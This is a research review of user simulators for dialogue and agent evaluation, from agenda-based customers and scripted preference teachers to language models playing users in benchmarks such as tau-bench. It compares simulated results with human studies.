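Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) introduced a design that many later researchers adopted in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. They had no recorded conversations to train their new system on, so they wrote a simulated customer by hand. The simulated customer doesn't need to produce speech because it exchanges dialogue acts with the system, which are short codes for what an utterance does, such as inform(food = Italian) or request(phone).

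The customer's goal consists of constraints, which describe the place the customer wants, and requests, which list the facts the customer has to find out. The agenda is a stack of acts still to perform, which the program adds to and removes from only at the top, apart from a clean-up after each system turn. A conversation runs as follows:

1. Draw a random goal from the system's database. Turn each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and stack them on top of a goodbye.
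2. Take a small random number of acts off the top. Together they form the customer's turn.
3. Read the system's reply and update the goal. The program fills in any requested facts and may add a constraint if the system asks about something new.
4. For each item in the reply, put one act on the agenda: a correction if the item contradicts the goal, an answer if it is a question, or an empty act if it needs no response.
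5. Delete empty acts, duplicates and requests that the system has already answered, then return to step 2.

Suppose the customer wants an Italian restaurant in the east of town, a table for four and the booking reference.

| What the system has just done | Agenda, top item first | Acts taken |
|---|---|---|
| Greeted the customer | Italian; east; table for four; ask for reference; goodbye | 1 |
| Misheard "Indian" and asked for a price range | correct to Italian; cheap; east; table for four; ask for reference; goodbye | 1 |
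| Asked whether Italian is right | yes; cheap; east; table for four; ask for reference; goodbye | 3 |
| Suggested a cheap Italian restaurant in the east | table for four; ask for reference; goodbye | 2 |
| Booked the table and given the reference | goodbye | 1 |

The simulated customer's goal initially had no price, so the program added "cheap" when the system asked. It kept that answer on the agenda for a turn and gave the correction first. A prerecorded script would have gone on to request the east of town, leaving the system searching for Indian food.

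Like a robot user, the simulated customer notices every contradiction immediately, but only in what the system tells it. If the system had recorded "Indian" without saying so, the customer could not have corrected the error until the system mentioned an Indian restaurant.

Schatzmann and colleagues set all the probabilities by hand and trained their system on tens of thousands of simulated conversations. Forty people then held 160 conversations with it, and in 145 of them (90.6%) it recommended a place that met all the constraints. The test was demanding because the speech recogniser got nearly 30% of the words wrong. The result shows that the simulator was good enough to train a working system, but the study didn't compare the system or the simulator with any others.

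### Telling simulated conversations from real ones

Two years earlier, *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) compared three older simulators, none of which has an agenda, with 697 real conversations about flights, hotels and rental cars. The bigram model chooses a reply based only on the system's last action. The Levin model allows only replies that suit that action, such as a date when the system asks for one, and the Pietquin model also takes account of a goal.

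The researchers gave each simulator the system's turns from real conversations that were not in the simulator's training data, and compared its replies with the real customers'. Precision is the share of simulated actions that matched something the customer did, and recall is the share of the customer's actions that the simulator predicted. If a customer gave a destination and a date, and the simulator gave a destination and a time, precision and recall would both be 50%.

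| Simulator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Levin | 38.0% | 31.6% |
| Pietquin | 40.2% | 33.4% |

Even the best figures look low, but the highest realistic score is unknown. A second real customer wouldn't have matched the first perfectly either, and, as with McGuinness and O'Connor's volunteers, nobody measured how closely people match one another.

Each simulator then held 150 full conversations. The four systems that had recorded the real conversations were unavailable, so the researchers wrote a substitute, which may account for some of the differences. The Levin and Pietquin models came close to real customers in average conversation length and number of actions per turn, but their conversations varied too little in length. Their simulated customers also completed more flight bookings than real ones and took longer over them, possibly because real people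 hang up when progress is slow. Real customers asked far more often for things the systems couldn't handle, such as a window seat. Simple counts like these were enough to tell the simulated conversations from the real ones.

The Pietquin model's goal improved its individual replies but made its completion figures less realistic than the Levin model's, probably because the goal never changed during the conversation, whereas real customers change their minds. McGuinness and O'Connor were similarly disappointed when they added randomness to their simulated user.

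### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, used the same three simulators to train a flight-booking system by trial and error. The system had to obtain and confirm the two cities, the date and the time. In training, it earned 20 points for completing the whole booking and lost a point for every action it took. To score the finished systems, the researchers instead gave 25 points for each detail obtained and 25 more for each one confirmed, again subtracting a point per action.

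The system trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested on that same model. The best of the four hand-written systems scored 108.2, but it was tested with real people, so the two scores are not directly comparable. When the researchers tested the bigram-trained system on the Pietquin model, its score fell to 62.9. The systems trained on the two better simulators, however, did about as well on the bigram model as the bigram-trained system did.

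The bigram-trained system had learned to repeat a detail in passing ("so, a flight to Boston") without asking anything, and it often did this and waited for the customer to confirm the detail. The bigram customer usually replied, but the Pietquin customer, like many real customers, stayed silent when the detail was correct, and the system lost a point for every wasted turn. This is a clearer case of overfitting than Amrehn and colleagues' tests of segmentation networks, because the learned behavior is visible.

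Real customers who are asked for several details at once would probably answer only some of the questions or hang up. None of the three simulators reproduced this, so testing on a second simulator could not reveal the fault. Every learned system opened by asking for all four details at once, and each asked for more than 90% of the missing details per turn on average, compared with 24 to 43% for the hand-written systems.

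No people took part in the experiment, but Schatzmann and colleagues checked their results against 643 recorded conversations. For each learned system, they measured how closely each conversation followed the system's choices, and whether the closer ones had scored higher. They could not simply replay the customers' words, because the customers had been responding to a different system. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained system, 0.21 for the Levin-trained one and 0.16 for the bigram-trained one. This ranking fits the other results, but the correlations are too weak to predict how well any of the systems would work.

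### How well simulation predicted results with people

In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, Schatzmann and Young (2009) tested with people the predictions of two agenda-based simulators. One followed hand-written rules. The other had the same goal and agenda, but its probabilities were estimated from 160 recorded conversations. The researchers trained one system on each simulator, and a third on the second simulator with artificial speech-recognition errors. 36 people each held two conversations with each system, 216 in total. A completed task earned 100 points, minus one for each turn.

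With people, the system trained on the data-based simulator scored 83.2 and the one trained on the hand-written simulator scored 72.2. People thought they had completed the task in 97.2% of conversations with the first system and 83.3% with the second. The simulations had predicted this order, but not the scores. At low error rates, conversations with people scored about 80 on average, compared with about 95 for the hand-written simulator and less than 60 for the data-based one. The data-based simulator therefore predicted scores less accurately, even though the system trained on it scored higher with people.

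The simulations were also wrong about the third system. They predicted that training with recognition errors would help, but on most measures people did better with the system trained without them. The simulated error rate of 25% was realistic, since the recogniser misunderstood 28.3% of people's turns, but the simulation overestimated the harm each error did. In Marinov and colleagues' work on PET scans, adding errors at the observed rate brought the robot user's scores closer to people's. In dialogue, a realistic error rate wasn't enough, because the simulated customer also has to recover from a misunderstanding as well as a person would.

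### Six simulators for one task

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulators of users finding and booking restaurants. Three chose their dialogue acts with an agenda and hand-written rules, and two with a network trained on real conversations. These five put the acts into words by filling in templates, reusing real customers' sentences or generating new text. The sixth used a single network for both steps.

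The researchers trained one system on each simulator. Ten volunteers rated the simulators' conversations. 100 crowd workers tried each trained system and reported whether it had solved their problem, and a partial solution counted as half.

| Simulator | Volunteers' rating of the simulator | System's success with its own simulator | System's average success with all six | Problems solved for people |
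|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Rules, real sentences | 3.74 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated text | 3.36 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Network, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Network, real sentences | 4.01 | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Single network | 2.64 | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

A developer who tested each system only with its own simulator would have ranked the system that did best with people fifth out of six. Success rates with a system's own simulator have a rank correlation of only 0.14 with success rates with people, compared with 0.83 for the average over all six simulators. These correlations are rough, because there are only six systems and the success rates with people have margins of error of 5 to 7 points, but they are good evidence for testing with several simulated users. The average still doesn't match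 the success rates with people. The system trained on the network simulator with real sentences succeeded 57% of the time on average with simulators and 82% of the time with people.

The volunteers' ratings of the simulators did not predict how well the trained systems would do with people (the rank correlation is −0.09). They rated the network with templates highest, but the system trained on it came second to last with people. Shi and colleagues found that the network-based simulators mostly followed the most common paths through a conversation and seldom asked whether there was another restaurant to choose from. Systems trained on them had little practice with that question, which real customers ask.

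A change in wording alone could also lower a system's success rate. The system trained on rules and templates succeeded in 97.5% of a separate set of 200 conversations with its own simulator, but in only 54% when the simulator kept its rules and used real customers' sentences. Segmentation has no close parallel, because a click conveys a position without any wording.

All these systems handled narrow tasks with a short list of details to fill in. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes how simulators take more work to write by hand as tasks grow more complex. Many researchers now use a language model to simulate the customer.

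### Scripted teachers

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the robot learns to do what the reward model scores highly. Later clips show the robot's new behaviour, so choices recorded for one robot are of limited use for another that has learned to move differently.

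Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a set of scripted teachers to answer in a person's place. They used simulated robot tasks that already have a reward. The teacher adds up the points in each clip and chooses clip A over clip B with probability

P(A) = exp(β × *S*(A)) / [exp(β × *S*(A)) + exp(β × *S*(B))],

where *S* is the clip's total, with the points at step *t* of an *H*-step clip multiplied by γ^(*H* − *t*). The setting β controls how reliably the teacher picks the higher total. If A has 3 points and B has 2, the teacher picks A 73% of the time when β is 1, half the time when β is 0, and always when β is extremely large. When γ is below 1, early steps count for less. At 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

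Lee and colleagues started with a perfect simulated teacher and changed one thing about it at a time. They tested two learning algorithms on four tasks, with ten runs each, and compared the results with those of robots that could see the true reward.

| Teacher | Difference from the perfect teacher | How well robots learned |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Fairly well |
| Stochastic | β = 1, so close choices are uncertain | Often poorly |
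| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers | Often poorly |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips score too low | Fairly well, and better than with the oracle on a hard task |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close | Fairly well, and better than with the oracle on a hard task |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9, so recent events count more | Plotted but not discussed |

Ties may have helped with the hard task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a difference that barely exists. The limits for skipping and ties rise as the robot improves, so the teacher becomes more demanding.

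The stochastic teacher is harder to interpret because its reliability depends on the size of the rewards. If the totals were 30 and 20 instead of 3 and 2, it would almost never choose the lower one, even with β still at 1. The same β can therefore produce frequent mistakes on one task and almost none on another.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) addressed the damage from wrong answers in *RIME* with a filter that drops answers that strongly contradict the reward model and reverses those that contradict it most. The filter made learning considerably more robust on six tasks when a scripted teacher reversed answers at random. It is well suited to random errors, but it might reverse valid answers from a person who consistently disagrees with the reward model.

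### Scripted teachers compared with people

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for the same tasks on answers from people and from a perfect scripted teacher. They took the clips from a fixed collection, so one set of human answers could train every model. The researchers, who knew robotics well, gave the human answers themselves, which took at most ten minutes for most tasks.

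People often disagreed with the scripted teacher on every group of tasks. When a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, for example, a person could see which clip showed it heading the right way, but the scripted teacher's total reward didn't reflect this. Given who the people were, carelessness is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. The reward more likely left out things they noticed. A simulated person based on that reward can never correct its omissions, just as one based on a tumour label can never correct the label for missing a tumour.

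The choice of teacher also affected the comparison between reward models. Older models assume that people add up points step by step, as the scripted teacher does, so testing with that teacher favors them. Kim and colleagues' model can give some moments more weight and take earlier events into account. With human answers, robots trained with it averaged 49 on the four maze tasks, compared with 20 and 24 for two older kinds of model and 59 for robots trained on the true reward. The new model did well with both teachers, but the older ones did worse on some tasks with human answers than with scripted ones, so testing with scripted answers alone would have understated the new model's advantage.

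Methods sometimes learn better from people's answers than from scripted ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of Kim and colleagues' model with another learning algorithm did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones, while the results of two other methods changed little. If the difference can go either way, no fixed correction could convert scores from scripted answers into scores from human ones.

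Researchers still use scripted teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates many users who each weigh several features of the robot's behaviour differently, then adds B-Pref-style errors that change 16% or 28% of the answers. Two simulated users can therefore disagree without either making a mistake, which couldn't happen if they shared a single reward. The researchers still supply the weights, though, and a feature they leave out can't influence any simulated user.

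### Choosing inputs without an error map

The findings about centres and edges concern where a robot user chooses to click. They have no counterpart in preference learning, because a scripted teacher only answers the questions it receives. The nearest equivalent is the choice of clips, which the learning system makes.

Asking for input where the system is least sure helped in preference learning, unlike in segmentation. Kohli and colleagues found that dots placed where the segmentation system was least sure worked poorly, partly because a dot can achieve more where the system is confidently wrong. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got better results by asking about the pairs of clips that the reward model was least sure of than by choosing pairs at random, even though the teacher called more of them ties. This is probably because the robot user in segmentation can find confident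 mistakes by looking at the ground truth, while the system learning from preferences can't, so its own uncertainty is one of the few things it can use to choose pairs.

Mistakes are also harder to repair in preference learning than in image segmentation. Someone who clicks on the carpet by mistake sees the mask spread and can correct it with the next click. A teacher who picks the wrong clip sees only later behaviour and can't trace it to that answer, which may be one reason why getting 10% of the answers wrong did so much harm.

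A tester also cannot settle a disputed preference by checking it against an incomplete reward. Kim and colleagues also had people compare the trained robots' behaviour in the mazes without knowing which reward model had trained each one. These people preferred the robots trained with the new model, though the judges were again the researchers themselves.

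## Language models in the role of the user

An agenda-based simulated customer can talk only about the details its programmer listed. It can ask for a cheap Italian restaurant, but it has no rules for judging an assistant's draft of a wedding speech or asking for a funnier one. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes rule-based simulated users as stable, repeatable and inexpensive, but limited in their wording and brittle in open-ended conversation. A language model needs only a description of the person and the task, and it can reply to almost anything, so it can test assistants that tutor, write documents or build websites.

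Some tests of chat assistants, such as MT-Bench, send messages written in advance rather than have a language model play the user. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) criticise the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow. They also point out that the user in a live test has to know something the assistant doesn't, such as a preference or a gap in the user's own understanding, because otherwise the assistant could do the whole task after the first message.

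### A hidden task and an automatic check

The benchmark tau-bench, released in 2024, tests customer-service agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The language model playing the customer receives written instructions that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to change the desk lamp in an order to the cheapest one available, have the difference put on a gift card, and find out how much money comes back. The test runs as follows:

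1. The simulated customer writes a message.
2. The agent replies, or uses software tools to look up and change records in the shop's database. It has to follow the shop's written policy.
3. They continue until the conversation ends.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for any required facts, such as the amount refunded.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The simulated customer doesn't grade the agent, so it affects the score only through what it writes. Unlike a robot user in segmentation, it can't check the result because it doesn't see the database, and it may end the conversation satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order.

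### Changing the model that plays the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
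| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The same agent scored almost 9 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced another Claude model as the simulated customer. A developer who upgraded the agent and the customer together could mistake that gain for an improvement in the agent. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks, but Seshadri and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

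### Customers in four countries

The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer, again with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles and chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. Each participant did four of these tasks. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22.

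With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for simulated customers. This small difference overstates the result agreement, because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers. The study's calibration gap, which is the average absolute difference across the six levels, weighted by the number of human attempts at each, was 15.1 points.

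Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The agent therefore probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance, and would have done better on them in a new set of runs even with the same simulated customer. Chance would also make some of the "always successful" tasks look too easy. Chance explains the drop from 60% to 39.0% less well, because a score in the middle can be too high or too low.

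This problem matters less for comparisons between groups of people, because the simulated scores are the same for all of them.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
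| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though the second figure comes from the group of 22. The researchers recruited White speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of the vernacular one, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from dialect itself. The differences between countries were not significant.

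No single simulated customer could match both American groups, and changing the instructions did not help every group. Telling the model to use fewer polite phrases reduced the calibration gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the gap for Indians by 7.9 points, while the equivalent change for Kenyans increased their gap by 8.6.

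The conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. But the human participants were role-playing from instructions, which may have caused some of their errors, since people returning their own purchases are unlikely to forget that they want a refund.

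### What simulated customers disclose

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 adults living in the United States with 31 simulated users, each based on a different language model. The adults covered all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. One participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. It needed three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

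When GPT-4o played the user, only 1.0% of its turns were three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's turns. It used a polite expression in 49.0% of turns, compared with 15.3% for people. On a set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in the first two turns, while people wrote 32% of theirs. An agent tested with these simulated users gets little practice at asking for missing information.

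People also objected to mistakes more bluntly. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant answered "No" and repeated "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. Across all conversations, GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These percentages are only a rough measure of how customers respond to mistakes, because the researchers counted changes by searching for phrases such as "instead" and did not check whether the agent had just made an error.

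*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in planning tasks. It compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, all about travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people tended to work step by step. The two groups were similar in whether they explored one topic in depth before moving to the next, and the assistants' answers were similarly useful to both. However, people talked to models from several companies, while simulated users talked only to OpenAI's GPT models.

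### Lifelike customers and accurate scores

The agent in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%, when most of the general-purpose models played the customer. The researchers attribute the difference to simulated customers who disclose everything early and keep cooperating when errors occur. A developer relying on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, compared with about 36 with people.

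The researchers also combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100, where 100 means identical to people. Four cover behaviour: style, disclosure, clarification and reaction to errors. The other two cover ratings and the agent's success rate on tasks of different difficulty. For each behaviour, the similarity score is

2 × the smaller rate / (the simulated rate + the human rate) × 100.

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or 48, and its short turns score 7. The score depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a rare habit can lower the index as much as a common one. If people do something in 1% of turns and a simulator does it in 4%, the score is only 40, although 97% of turns might be unaffected.

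The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of people with one another. But a higher score did not always mean more accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet its calibration gap was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and had a gap of 17.2. The researchers grouped tasks by their average difficulty across all the simulators, so chance in one simulator's results had much less influence than in the earlier study. Claude may have matched people's results well despite matching their inputs poorly because some of its unrealistic habits made little difference to the agent or cancelled each other out.

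It was difficult to make the simulated customer more lifelike through instructions. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its turns that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration gap grew from 18 to 29 points. The researchers tested one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

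The human results are also limited because the researchers kept only the conversations that passed GPT-5's screening for good role-playing and careful survey answers. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. The screening removed spam, but it may also have removed some of the confused or uncooperative behaviour that the study was meant to measure.

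### Ratings from people, models and the database

A simulated user can also rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with people's and found that the model rated the experience too highly. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's range for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance. Its ratings of task completion were slightly lower than people's.

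The automatic check did not agree well with people either. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Sometimes the check is at fault, because it accepts only one final database state, even if another would satisfy the customer, and gives the same pass for completing a request and for correctly refusing one that policy forbids. People can also be wrong, because they don't see the database and may believe a refund has gone through when it hasn't. Testers therefore need both the check, to measure what the agent did, and people's ratings, to measure how the customer experienced it.

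### A medical trial with three kinds of test

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared fixed questions, simulated patients and real participants in a randomised trial, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

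Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

Much of the loss occurred in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations with people, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People then often failed to include the relevant condition in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so people without medical training had difficulty choosing between them.

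The models' scores on fixed questions poorly predicted how well people did when using them. The researchers tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

Simulated patients did not predict the human results well either. When a language model replaced each participant, the scores were higher and less varied, and correlated only weakly with people's. Unlike the exam questions, the simulated patients could respond to the assistant, but to predict the human results they would also have needed to omit symptoms and misjudge advice as people did. Both may be difficult to imitate for a model that can understand the whole medical description.

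### Where simulated ratings matched people's

Dou and colleagues found much better agreement. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers either worked through a maths problem or wrote a document with help from one of nine language models. The workers also rated the models. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations with the same models, and a separate instance of GPT-4o rated the results.

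With a simple prompt, GPT-4o wrote 89.5 words per message in the maths task, compared with 15.5 for people. Adding a profile of one real user, including habits such as message length and how the person gave feedback, cut this to 23.5 words. It also raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. These correlations cover 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type.

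Only part of the remaining disagreement comes from the simulated user. Even when GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with the users' own. Replacing people with simulated users lowered the correlation by only about 0.06 more for the maths conversations, but by 0.19 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for a human one.

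However, the profiles may have made agreement easier. GPT-4o extracted each profile from a real conversation with an assistant, so it could have recorded a reaction to that assistant as a lasting trait. If a bad tutor annoyed someone, the profile might describe her as critical, and the simulated user would then be critical of the same tutor. Building profiles from conversations with a different assistant would remove this advantage.

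Assistants of similar quality are still hard to tell apart using simulated users. The researchers used their best simulated users to test 18 assistants, and 17 of them received average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for their conversations about documents. The other, Phi-3 Medium, received 5.57. Real users' ratings vary a lot. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 56% of these their ratings differed by more than one point.

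Simulated users can also reach the same outcome as real people while making different choices. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a "digital twin" of each, a language-model agent given that person's background. The twins matched people on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that were predicted. If people bought something in 82% of sessions, a program that always bought would also score 0.9. The twins could still help a designer find faults in the shopping assistant, since their design feedback resembled people's. They reported lower satisfaction than the people did, so simulated users are not always too generous.

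### Models trained to write like users

Developers train most chat models to be helpful assistants, which may explain why these models are so cooperative when they play users. Some researchers instead train simulators on the human side of real conversations. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues, who did this and found that assistants scored substantially lower when tested with the new simulators. They concluded that overly cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses.

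A lower agent score does not prove that the simulated user is realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues included four models trained for user simulation or humanlike behaviour, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. When the simulated customer confuses its role in this way, the agent being tested may fail even if it made no mistake.

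A larger model does not necessarily imitate a user better. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge to distinguish simulated replies from those of a particular real user. As simulators, GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored only slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained for the task. Training the smaller model to make its replies harder to distinguish from the user's improved its score more than the other training methods did.

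Training can also improve simulators' ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, at every model size tested, trained simulators' ratings of Dou and colleagues' conversations matched people's ratings more closely than prompted models' ratings did. The simulators rated each turn of conversations that real people had already held, so the result supports using them as judges but doesn't show that their own messages would lead a conversation in a realistic direction.

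### Planting faults in a simulated user

A test of simulators is useful only if it detects bad ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked this by damaging a simulator on purpose. They started with real sessions in which people and agents had made things such as websites, games and designs. GPT-5.6 Terra played each person again with a new agent, once normally and once with one of ten faults:

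- favouring one agent by excusing its errors and praising it more warmly;
- staying critical because the original person had been dissatisfied with a different agent;
- approving broken work;
- stopping too early;
- giving all the requirements at the start;
- pursuing a different goal;
- dropping requirements;
- writing in a different style;
- switching language;
- diagnosing and fixing the agent's bugs.

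The researchers then applied the measures from three existing evaluation suites. They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a suite gave the damaged version a reliably lower score. SimulatorArena detected six faults, as did SWE-Together, which is based on software developers' sessions. *VISTA* (2026), which rates simulated users on qualities such as human-likeness, coherence and consistency with their goal, detected five. The researchers' new suite detected all ten.

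All three existing suites failed to detect simulated users' favouritism towards one agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Each biased conversation can look natural by itself because some people are easy to please. Detecting the bias requires comparing how the same simulated user treats different agents. The new suite does this by ranking the agents from simulated users' reactions and comparing that ranking with one based on real users' reactions.

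The new suite's advantage on this fault was smaller than "detected" and "missed" suggest. Favouritism lowered its measure of rank agreement by 0.04 and SimulatorArena's by 0.03, but the margin of error for SimulatorArena's drop included zero. A second experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers replaced some of the normal conversations with biased ones and calculated how often a measure scored the unbiased set higher. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

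| Share of normal conversations replaced | New suite | Best of the three existing suites |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Even the new suite would usually miss mild favouritism. Another fault made simulated users stop early. Because normal simulated users wrote more messages than people, this fault made session lengths more realistic, and none of the suite's measures of group behaviour detected it. The suite's check on whether the user kept to the original requirements did detect it. The researchers designed both the faults and the suite, so a test with faults chosen by someone else would be more convincing.

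The problem was worse when simulated users approved broken work. When every conversation contained this fault, even VISTA's best measure scored the damaged set higher about 99% of the time. A user who accepts everything rarely contradicts the instructions and can seem very consistent. Developers who used such a score to select training conversations would keep the ones an agent would learn least from about its mistakes.

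Undamaged simulators made similar errors. In one session, the simulated user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files, while another supplied only text prompts for generating the images elsewhere, yet the simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one from SimulatorArena, running on GPT-5-mini, ranked nine agents most like real users did, putting 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched only 26 pairs, although it resembled real users more closely, both as a group and individually. It is uncertain which of the two ranks agents more like real users do, because they differ by only four pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions behind both rankings.

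### Which models have played the user

| Study | Models in the user's role |
|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o; four others, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o for the comparison with people; also Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | 31 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi-K2.5 |
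| Zhou, Hsu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra for the planted faults; also Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and MIMESIS-9B |

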